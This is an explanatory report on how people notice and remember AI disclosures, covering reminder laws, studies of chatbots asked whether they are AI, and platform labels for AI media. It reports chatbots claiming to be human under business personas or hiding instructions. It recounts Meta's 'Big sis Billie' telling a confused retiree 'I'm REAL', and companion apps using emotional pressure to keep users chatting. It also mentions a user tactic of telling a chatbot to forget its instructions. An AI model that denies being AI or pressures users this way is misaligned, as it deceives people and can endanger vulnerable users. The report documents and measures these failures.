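Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people keep track of AI sources without being prompted. They asked 101 German speakers, aged 18 to 50, to imagine researching facts for a pub quiz. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content, as on ChatGPT, and three with human-written content, as on Wikipedia. The researchers did not point out this difference. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. After another task, they took a surprise test that mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, they said it was new or named the site it came from.

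Psychologists have long used this method, called "Who Said What?", to find out from people's mistakes whether they mentally sort speakers by attributes such as gender or age. For example, 100 people might recognise the statement "Volleyball was invented in Massachusetts", which they saw on ChatGPT, but not remember the site. If they have all forgotten that it came from an AI too, they guess evenly among all six sites. If 40 of them remember that it came from an AI, those 40 guess only among the three AI sites.

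| | Choose ChatGPT (correct) | Choose another AI site | Choose a human-written site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody remembers it was an AI | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| 40 remember it was an AI | 23 | 47 | 30 |

The number of correct answers hardly changes, but the wrong answers move towards the other AI sites. In the last column, 30 people chose a human-written site where blind guessing would have produced 50, so a researcher can infer that 1 − 30/50 = 40% remembered. Metzger and colleagues fitted a fuller model that also allows for people who remember the exact site, favour one kind of site when they guess, or claim to recognise statements they never saw.

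Participants remembered the statements well but rarely remembered where they came from. They remembered the exact site an estimated 5% of the time for human-written sites and 1% for AI-written ones. When they recognised a statement but had forgotten the exact site, they remembered whether the site was written by a human or an AI an estimated 12% of the time for human-written sites and 0% for AI-written ones, although the margin of error for the AI-written sites allows for about 10%. Together, these estimates imply that someone who recognised a statement from an AI-written site would attribute it to an AI-written site about 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

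The screenshots carried no explicit AI labels, so this result is not evidence that people forget AI notices. Participants may also have ignored the websites altogether, whoever wrote them, and trivia gives people little reason to care about the source. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up that makes the sources stand out more.

The finding matters most where people see AI and human information together, as on a search page with an AI summary above the ordinary links, and less in a chat with a single bot, where there is only one source to remember. Emma's patients also hear from nurses and read the surgery's website, so a notice at the start of a phone call may not help them remember later who told them what. If the source of a piece of advice matters, the surgery would do better to label the advice itself with its source, for instance in a confirming text message.

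### Knowing and not thinking about it

*Generative Confidants* (2026) draws on diaries, interviews and chat transcripts from people who turn to AI for emotional support. Many participants said the replies created a believable illusion of talking to another person. The transcripts help explain why. In eight participants' chats, the AI claimed to be present or to have feelings, with lines such as "I'm so damn proud of you". It repeatedly assured twelve participants that it would always be there for them.

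People who describe the feeling of talking to a person as an illusion presumably know they are talking to an AI. A notice would tell them nothing new, but it might bring the fact back to mind. This is a better argument for reminders than the idea that users forget what they downloaded. No one seems to have measured how long a notice stays in mind during an absorbing conversation, so we don't know whether a sensible interval would be ten minutes or three hours.

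### Why people stop seeing repeated notices

A reminder works only if people still take it in. People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. Computer security researchers have studied this for years because people click past warnings they have seen before. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which Anderson and colleagues showed people the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. The drop was larger for security warnings than for ordinary software.

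According to *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021), people who have grown used to one warning also respond less to new ones that look like it. People may therefore respond less to a chatbot's AI banner, even the first time they see it, if it resembles the cookie notices they regularly dismiss.

Changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. *APOLLO* (2024), a paper on phishing emails, cites evidence that polymorphic warnings, which vary in look or content, resist habituation significantly better than fixed ones. The paper reports no known use of them against phishing in browsers or email programs. A standard AI badge is useful partly because people learn to recognise it, which makes varying AI notices more difficult. A company could keep the badge and the key words and vary the colour or position, but there seems to be no test of this with AI notices.

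A company will expect too much from its reminders if it assumes that people are as likely to notice each one as the first. Suppose, using invented rates, that 70% of people notice a banner the first time. If each later showing has the same independent 70% chance of being noticed, three showings reach 97% of people (1 − 0.3³). If wear-out halves the chance each time, from 70% to 35% to 17.5%, three showings reach 84%. If the 30% who missed the first banner never look at banners, repetition reaches nobody new.

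Unlike Emma's opening line, each security warning may concern a different website, so ignoring one is dangerous. Emma's line gives the same fact every time, so a regular caller who no longer notices it loses nothing as long as she remembers the fact. Wear-out becomes a problem when the facts change, for example if a chat passes from a bot to an employee and the notice of the change looks just like the previous twenty notices.

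### Why lawmakers want reminders

Lawmakers required companion chatbots to repeat their notices to protect users as well as to prevent them from mistaking chatbots for people. News reports and lawsuits had linked chatbots to several suicides, some of them of teenagers. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the reasoning is that people will be less likely to grow close to a chatbot or depend on it if they are reminded that it cannot feel human emotion. Neuroscience News reports that a team studying chatbot addiction also thinks reminders within the chat could help.

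States acted before anyone had tested this. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislators, found little evidence to establish which design features cause emotional harm to users in general. It still recommended legislation, on the grounds that some users had suffered extreme harm and that waiting for proof had gone badly with social media. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that a reminder is the right action. The report also warns about the risks of untested solutions.

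### The argument that reminders could backfire

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, published the main case against these rules in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue, without a new experiment, that people who seek out a companion chatbot already know what it is and become attached to it anyway.

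They also argue that a reminder could strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. A message stressing that the listener is not human could therefore encourage more confiding. Some users draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". A reminder could hurt these users by bringing up that sadness when they already feel alone.

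| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Users know the companion is an AI and become attached anyway | Several studies of users |
| People confide because a machine won't judge them | Some studies, with evidence on the other side |
| Confiding strengthens attachment | Decades of research, mostly on human relationships |
| A reminder makes people confide more | Conjecture |
| Some users are sad that their companion isn't human | Recent research on users |
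| A reminder brings on that sadness or makes it worse | Conjecture |
| A reminder could increase suicidal thoughts in a few users | Conjecture, prompted by individual cases |

The steps that involve the reminder itself are conjectures. Campos-Castillo was careful about the most serious one in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*. She discussed two teenagers who had regularly talked to chatbots before their deaths. Both had repeatedly written a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She said it was unclear whether interest in such communities had led to risky chatbot use, or whether outside stress and mental health struggles had led to both. A few cases like these can justify caution and further study, but they can't establish that reminders are dangerous.

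#### Attachment among people who know

The first step in the table is the best supported. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships. Replika users almost certainly know that it is an AI, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference.

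Psychologists disagree about what to call these bonds. De Freitas thinks they meet the established criteria for attachment, such as distress at separation and turning to the companion for comfort. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found the bonds meaningful but did not find proof of true attachment or of a distinct addiction. People can have a strong bond of either kind and still correctly believe that the companion is an AI, so the dispute has limited bearing on reminders.

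#### Whether people confide because it is a machine

The claim about confiding has weaker support. It fits the shoppers who preferred a chatbot when they bought embarrassing products. But PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam, and opened up more to Sam. The sample is tiny, and the questions covered topics like work and health, where people may have had little to be ashamed of.

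*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger study. Its 492 participants had text conversations designed to build closeness quickly, with replies written in advance by humans or by a language model. In the more personal conversations, the AI's replies made people feel closer than the human replies did, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

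These two results give the lawmakers some support, because they suggest that people feel closer to a partner they believe is human. But both experiments changed what people believed at the start by deceiving some of them. A reminder to a Replika user doesn't change whether they believe their partner is human, so it may not have the same effect.

#### Knowing it is an AI but thinking it has feelings

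Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's point that users already know they are talking to AI applies only to where the words come from. A user can be certain that her companion is software and still suspect that it will be lonely when she logs off. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to leave, with lines like "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a separate sample from the general public, such tactics kept people chatting longer. De Freitas attributes this to the urge to look after someone in distress, in addition to the user's own wish for comfort.

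A reminder that the companion does not need the user might weaken that pull, since it addresses the belief that the companion does, which "this is not a human" does not. Similarly, in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people about the chatbot's purpose had an effect, but telling them about its identity did not. Nobody seems to have tested such a reminder on companions, and a company that showed it while its characters begged users to stay would be contradicting itself.

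### What the experiments have tested

No randomised trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared users who received repeated identity reminders with users who received none and tracked their beliefs over days or weeks. The AI banners described earlier stayed on screen for a single session. Guingrich and Graziano followed Replika users for three weeks but did not vary reminders.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the closest field study. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users used a browser extension in which a second AI model checked each reply in their usual chats. A small marker appeared under the reply, and users could click it to read about any problem. The extension checked for fourteen kinds of problem, including a chatbot presenting itself as having humanlike feelings or experiences. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of possible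 harms, but this did not clearly change how they behaved, though one reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how often the chatbot flattered them.

All 45 participants used the extension, so some of the awareness they reported may come from taking part in a study about AI risks. The markers should also lose their effect more slowly than a legal reminder, because they appeared in response to something the chatbot had just written and explained what was wrong with it. If they had no clear effect on behaviour, a fixed sentence every three hours is unlikely to do better.

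Experiments that change how the chatbot itself talks have found clearer effects. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated a chatbot in a "relational" and a "transparent" style. They felt closer to the relational one (3.62 against 2.83) and trusted it somewhat more (3.95 against 3.64), but their ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports similar results from Italy, where a warm, empathetic style made people feel closer to a chatbot than a factual style did.

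The effect also appears over longer periods. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking versions raised every measure of attachment, including how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking AI, so lowering the setting slightly from its maximum might not help. Lawmakers who want to reduce dependence have better evidence for regulating how companions talk than for adding a notice without changing the conversation.

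People may also carry their impressions of one chatbot over to the next. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that how people saw their own AI companions strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. A reminder in a new app may therefore have to counter impressions formed over months of conversations elsewhere.

A company could run a proper trial of reminders in California. New York requires the three-hour reminder for everyone, but California sets no interval for adults, so the company could give all its adult users there an opening notice and randomly choose half to receive reminders as well. If the lawmakers are right, the reminder group should become less dependent, but if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, that group should confide more or feel worse, especially after a reminder in the middle of an emotional conversation. The researchers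 would have to watch for distress throughout and stop the reminders for anyone who seemed to be harmed by them. They would also need many heavy users, since few others would reach a three-hour reminder.

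## Whether chatbots say they are AI when asked

A patient who missed or forgot Emma's opening line can still ask whether Emma is a real person, and the answer may be the only disclosure the patient gets. It may also be the only disclosure from any service whose owner left out the notice, by accident or on purpose. Utah's law relies on this answer for disclosure by ordinary businesses.

Gausen and colleagues accept that self-identification on request cannot help people who never think to ask, such as victims of fraudsters who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. They still expect it to offer some protection, because a fraudster must either risk being asked or work to stop the AI from answering truthfully. They prefer disclosure on request to disclosure at intervals because it lets people who enjoy role play with a chatbot keep the illusion until they choose to break it.

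### How people ask

*RealityTest* (2026), a second study from the AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 UK adults, 63% of whom said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then showed 784 people in 49 countries the last message of an imagined conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether it was with a human or an AI. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in five languages.

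In 31% of the replies, people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Another 18% asked about the speaker's life, with questions like "Are you married?", and 11% requested something a machine might not manage, such as a video call. About 3% tried to trick the software, for instance by telling it to forget its instructions and provide a pancake recipe. The remaining 37% did not try to find out. Some of these people misunderstood the task, while others checked whether the company was genuine or ended the conversation. Since the researchers had told everyone to find out whether they were talking to an AI, ordinary callers would probably ask directly much less often.

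Gausen and colleagues' proposal requires disclosure only when someone asks whether they are talking to a human or an AI, so it doesn't cover indirect questions. If a suspicious caller asked a chatbot how many cats it has, the chatbot could give a number without breaking the rule, and the caller would reasonably take the answer as evidence that she was talking to a person.

### The AI Security Institute's first test

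Researchers were testing chatbots' answers to this question before ChatGPT. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) collected more than 6,000 example questions to help developers build software that recognises when someone is asking whether it is a robot. It found that systems then often failed to disclose that they were AI, and that one, Blender, explicitly claimed to be human. Current models rarely misunderstand the question, and their answers depend much more on the role a business has given them.

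A business assigns a chatbot's role in a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user normally cannot see. In March 2026, Gausen and colleagues published a test that combined 20 ways of asking with 35 system prompts. Five prompts set up a plain assistant. The other thirty gave the model one of five human personas, either in a few words or with an added 200-word description of the character. Some of these thirty gave no further instructions, some also told the model to stay in character, and some told it to hide that it was an AI. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 text trials per model.

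The researchers tested six models in text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next and Hume's EVI, which is designed for voice. They also asked GPT-4o and EVI spoken questions in six synthetic voices, bringing the total to 42,000 cases.

GPT-4o sorted the answers into three groups. In explicit disclosures, the chatbot clearly said it was an AI. In ambiguous answers, it avoided the question, as in "Okay, so like... am I a human? That's kinda deep for me." In the third group, it claimed to be human or denied being an AI. Only explicit disclosures counted as successes. Two of the researchers graded 200 answers and disagreed with GPT-4o on only two of them about whether the answer was a disclosure.

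As plain assistants, most models almost always said they were AI when asked, though EVI did so much less often. Giving them a simple persona with a name, an age and a sex cut the disclosure rate to under 50% for most of the text models. Longer persona descriptions generally lowered it further, and so did telling the model to stay in character. When the system prompt told the models to hide that they were AI, each disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of text cases.

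This weakens Gausen and colleagues' argument that self-identification stays with the model wherever a business installs it, since a business can currently remove it with one sentence. The researchers began each system prompt with an instruction to disclose, but where the prompt also instructed the model to hide that it was an AI, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero. They suggest training models to treat disclosure as a rule that no business can switch off, as developers already try to do with other safety rules. Another option is a filter that detects the question and blocks evasive answers.

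The test used only English and only the first message of a conversation. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and few callers would ask whether they were in a "dialogue with a human-like algorithm". None of the 20 questions contained the word "real", which a worried person might well use.

### Newer models and people's own questions

*RealityTest* addressed these weaknesses by using the direct questions its participants had written or spoken, 573 in text and 396 in speech. It tested 17 text models and 6 speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent, a dating match or a companion. The system prompts described the role but did not mention disclosure. The table shows selected estimates, adjusted for the language, the situation and the wording of the question.

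| Model | Disclosed when asked in text | Disclosed when asked in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 92% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 86% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 66% | Not tested |
| Voxtral Small (Mistral) | 54% | 48% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 41% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13% | Not tested |
| GPT-Audio (OpenAI) | Not tested | 57% |
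| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 8% | Not tested |

Developers have released newer models since, so this ranking is not a reliable guide for buyers. Newer or larger models are also not necessarily more likely to disclose that they are AI, since Opus 4.6 is newer and larger than Haiku 4.5 but disclosed less often.

The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did, at 26% versus 18% in text and 37% versus 10% in speech. Even Haiku 4.5 disclosed only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. When the researchers asked the same question five times in the same situation, most models usually gave the same kind of answer every time. Each repeat was in a separate conversation, not a follow-up, but the results suggest that a caller who gets an evasive reply would do better to rephrase the question than to repeat it.

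The models disclosed that they were AI least often in the settings where deception would do the most harm. They did so on average 17% of the time in text conversations on dating apps and 23% in text scams, compared with 35% to 40% in customer service. In health triage, the role most like Emma's, the rate was 51% to 59%. In 35% of all graded answers, the model explicitly claimed to be human, and another 20% were ambiguous.

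A rough calculation shows how little protection this gives. If 31% of the people who wonder about a customer service agent ask directly, and 40% of those get a clear answer, then:

**0.31 × 0.40 ≈ 0.12**

Only about one in eight people who are already suspicious would learn the truth this way. Some others would learn it by asking a second time or because an indirect question happened to produce a disclosure.

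*RealityTest* also took the three models that disclosed most in each medium and told them to hide that they were AI. Their disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%, so the weakness found in March was not limited to older or less honest models. Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 messages, the same model might disclose much more often in one situation and much less often in another.

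### Chatbots with a professional role

A user may also ask a chatbot where its knowledge comes from, especially if it gives medical or financial advice. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how 16 openly available models answered such questions. The models played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, or had no human role. In each conversation, Diep asked the same four questions, starting with how the model had acquired its knowledge, but did not ask whether it was an AI.

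The models mentioned being an AI in more than 99.8% of 6,400 answers when they had no human role, compared with 36.2% of 12,800 answers when they had a professional one. The rate was 60% for the financial adviser role and 24% for the neurosurgeon role, where it was only 3.8% in replies to the opening question. In one conversation, the model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

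The system prompts gave the models this human experience, so the models were following instructions when they claimed it. Their answers don't show what they would have said if asked directly whether they were AI. But the results show that a developer who tests a model only without such a prompt will learn almost nothing about the product a patient uses.

Diep also tried to fix the problem without removing the role. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's prompt raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and describing the job as role play lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the specific instruction ranged from a fall of 8 points in one model to a rise of nearly 90 in another.

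This looks more promising than Gausen and colleagues' attempt to add a disclosure instruction, probably because Diep's prompts did not also tell the models to hide that they were AI. A surgery that wants Emma to be honest about being an AI may be able to achieve much of this by adding one sentence to the prompt, if it then tests the result. That sentence does not protect people from a business that wants to deceive them, because the business writes the instructions.

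### What developers' own rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets businesses give its Claude models a persona and restrict what they discuss, but gives users some entitlements that businesses cannot override. It also asks Claude to be honest with people it deals with on someone else's behalf, such as the other side in a negotiation. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes its rule that Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even when it is playing another AI character. The word "sincerely" seems to allow an exception when users ask as part of a role play they set up.

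In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI nearly 90% of the time when it had no role, but less than 5% of the time when its system prompt told it to hide this. The low rate does not prove that Claude broke Anthropic's rule, because the rule forbids denying being an AI and the test measured disclosure. A reply like "I'm here to help with your account" does neither. A caller who hears it may still think she is talking to a person, so a ban on denial is weaker than a duty to answer.

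OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for how models should behave. Its models still varied widely in *RealityTest*, from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for GPT-5.1, and the researchers think this reflects different training decisions. A regulator would therefore need to test each model in the role it will play, whatever its developer has published.

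### "Big sis Billie"

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he had been messaging on Facebook and took for a woman. He had suffered a stroke years earlier, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York and died three days later. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, reconstructed what he saw from the chat transcript, which his family provided.

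The conversation had two AI notices. The first, at the top, read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate", but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The second was the letters "AI" under Billie's name, in smaller type. Her profile picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta says is meant to show that a profile is authentic. Someone unsure whether Billie was real could easily have taken the check mark as confirmation that she was. The chat was also in the same inbox as Bue's messages from family and friends.

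The chatbot told Bue it had feelings for him and suggested meeting in person. He repeatedly asked whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied. When he asked where she lived, it gave him a New York street address, an apartment number and a door code.

Horwitz found nothing in Meta's more than 200 pages of internal chatbot rules to stop a chatbot from telling users it was a real person or proposing to meet them. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children but kept those allowing it with adults. Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters were still suggesting meetings and assuring users they were real people. Washington's ban on chatbots that claim to be human is aimed at this kind of answer, though a company might argue that "real"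 does not expressly mean "human".

Under the formula, Meta could say that it had shown Bue a notice. The transcript doesn't show whether he noticed either notice or understood what "AI" meant. When his wife and daughter opened the chat after his fall, his daughter immediately said it was an AI, and his wife replied, "It's a what?" If Bue knew no more about AI than his wife did, reading the term "AI" could not have corrected his belief.

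Self-identification on request depends on the user asking, and Bue did ask. His daughter thinks he probably wouldn't have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot, Billie, hadn't said it was real. She may be right, but Bue was confused and fond of Billie, and nobody can know how he would have responded to a truthful answer.

### When the notice and the chatbot disagree

There are good reasons to expect people to believe the chatbot over the notice. The chatbot's claim comes later and answers the question the person has just asked, while the notice is the same for everyone and may have scrolled out of sight. On the other hand, the notice comes from the company, and a user who knows that chatbots make things up might trust the notice more. Meta even warned in its notice that messages could be inaccurate, so a careful reader could have doubted the chatbot's claim "I'm REAL".

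Some indirect evidence suggests that the conversation influences people more than a notice does. Diep cites a 2024 experiment by Luise Metzger and colleagues in which a chatbot's authoritative style made people trust it more, and warning them beforehand that it might be inaccurate did not reduce that trust. But the warning was about accuracy rather than identity, and the chatbot did not directly contradict it, so the result could differ when a chatbot claims to be human despite a disclosure notice.

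An experiment could settle this by randomly varying whether participants see an AI label and whether the chatbot answers the identity question truthfully, evades it or claims to be human. The researchers would then ask participants what they thought they had been talking to. If the label protects people, those who saw it should mostly give the right answer even after the chatbot claimed to be human. The researchers would have to tell participants the truth immediately afterwards, and it would be hard to justify including people as vulnerable as Bue.

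The same experiment would show whether people believe a truthful answer. None of the tests of models measured this, because software graded the replies and no person was in the conversation. A listener who hears "I'm an AI" may still take it for a joke. In Corti and Gillespie's experiment, a woman spoke a chatbot's words face to face, and most people decided she was only pretending to be a chatbot. A caller who hears Emma say "I'm an AI" in a warm, slightly hesitant voice might also think Emma is a person pretending.

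## Platform labels on accounts and posts

Nobody can ask a video whether AI made it, so people on social media depend on platform labels. Many AI posts never get one.

### How a label reaches a post and how it gets lost

The simplest way for a platform to find out that AI made a post is for the uploader to declare it, though an uploader who wants to deceive people can choose not to. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all let uploaders declare AI content. X does not require them to, and Instagram requires it for realistic video and audio but not for still images. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media that could pass for genuine) to disclose them, but it exempts anyone acting in a purely personal capacity.

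Many AI tools also write a record of origin into the files they produce, which a platform can read when someone uploads the file. The main standard is Content Credentials, also known as C2PA, a cryptographically signed record of the tool that made a file and how people edited it. A screenshot does not keep this record. Platforms also look for different formats, so a label can fail to appear even when nobody is trying to hide a file's origin. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported in its article *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) that Instagram read IPTC's own metadata tag but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. An image from Meta's AI could therefore get a label on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. Pinterest read both formats, but could not interpret the more complex version of Content Credentials that Google used.

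Software can instead look for traces of AI in the picture itself. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. Such a system can catch files that carry no record of origin, but it will also flag some genuine ones, so YouTube lets creators remove this system's labels, though not labels based on more reliable signals. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their own work is marked as AI.

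Instagram has also introduced a label that AI creators can apply to their whole account. It saves them from declaring each post, but like the post labels, it depends on their honesty.

Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two taps away. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, compared with all of those on TikTok and X.

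### How often AI posts carry a label

In October 2025, The Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and it put the disclosure in the description. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials from the file, so anyone who downloaded and reposted the video would share it without them.

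In the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a larger test than the single video, covering 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. Only 169 (33%) received a label. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

Two audits in 2026 found higher rates. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 files with ten tools, uploaded all of them to three platforms and only the eight videos to YouTube, and checked for labels a day later. Of the 59 uploads, 36 (61%) got a label.

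| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram's improvement is probably real, though the two audits used different files. In September it labelled all four files from Google's Gemini and OpenAI, so it had probably begun to read Content Credentials. YouTube, by contrast, labelled everything from OpenAI's tools in March but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test. Each platform was tested on so few files that two or three different results would change the ranking.

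These tests were run under conditions that favored the platforms, because the researchers left the files intact and 15 of the 17 in September carried a detectable signal. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by other people, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 500 of them closely. Among the 400 found through such news and politics searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

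Platforms now apply more of the AI labels themselves. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that 58% of AI content on TikTok had no label in one round of data collection and 41% in another. TikTok had applied only one of the labels, and creators had applied the rest. A year later, creators had applied 37% of the labels on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram.

The upload tests used only AI files, so they don't show how often platforms put an AI label on a genuine photograph.

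### What people read into a label

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a news article about protests in California with either the news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. When asked afterwards, 45.8% of those who saw the AI image without a label said it was AI-generated, as did 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit. People evidently could not tell the two apart. The headroom for the unlabelled AI image, meaning the share of people who did not already say it was AI-generated, was 54%.

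Labelling the AI image significantly raised the share of people who recognised it, but many mistakes remained. Adena and colleagues suspect that many people did not pay attention to the label, even though participants spent an average of more than a minute and a half on the page. People usually look at a post in a feed for a few seconds, so they may miss even more labels there. A label's wording may also affect how long people look at it. In an eye-tracking experiment with 60 school pupils in Henan, Chen and colleagues found that participants looked longer at "Image is AI-generated" than at a wordier label in the same place, which described how the AI had learned and urged caution.

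The wording of a label also affects what people conclude from it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Epstein and colleagues in which people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. "Manipulated" is therefore a poor label for identifying AI content, because it suggests that the person who posted the picture meant to deceive, and it could equally describe a photograph that someone altered by hand.

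Experiments have produced different results on how much harsher wording adds to a label's effect. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in what a post showed by 0.14 standard deviations, while "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found almost no difference between "AI-generated" (0.27) and "misleading" (0.28) among 877 German Instagram users. Smaller text under both of their labels stated that AI had generated the media, which may be why the two had such similar effects.

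Believing that AI made a picture is different from believing that the picture is false. *It Works When It Works*, a study of political images, measured these beliefs separately. Labels made people think that humans were less involved in making an image, but did not change how true they thought it was. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked only whether the event in the picture had happened. Participants who suspected only that AI had made the picture had no other way to say so, so their answers may exaggerate how much the "AI-generated" label made them doubt the event.

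The labels in *It Works When It Works* had this effect whether or not AI had made the image, so people will also believe a wrong label. After users complained that its "Made with AI" label falsely flagged their pictures, Meta hurriedly changed the wording to "AI info". The new phrase is harder to call wrong only because it claims less. It could refer to a photograph from which AI removed a lamp post or to an AI-generated image of a flood that never happened. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) describes YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content", which doesn't mention AI, and TikTok's "Creator labeled as AI-generated", which is more informative because it also identifies who applied the label. No experiment seems to have compared "AI info" with these alternatives.

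Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a test of ten label designs that differed in tone, colour, icon, position and detail. All ten led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but people trusted some of the labels more than others. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded more favourably to an AI news image when the label gave protecting someone's privacy as the reason for using AI than when it gave saving money as the reason or was a plain disclaimer.

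### What people infer from a missing label

When some posts have an AI label, people may conclude that the others are human-made. How far they should do so depends on the share of posts that are AI (a) and the share of those AI posts that get a label (c). If platforms never label human-made posts by mistake, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an unlabelled post is AI:

**P(AI | no label) = a × (1 − c) / (1 − a × c)**

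Suppose that a quarter of posts are AI, roughly the share that a 2025 audit found in top search results on Instagram and TikTok. Suppose also that a third of those are labeled, as with the deepfakes in September. Out of 1,000 posts, 250 are AI, and about 83 of those are labeled. That leaves 167 AI posts among the 917 without a label, or 18%. Someone who sees no label should therefore lower their estimate that a post is AI from 25% to 18%. The table shows the result for other assumptions.

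| Share of AI posts with a label | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI, if 25% of posts are AI | The same, if 50% of posts are AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| 33% | 18% | 40% |
| 61% | 12% | 28% |
| 90% | 3% | 9% |

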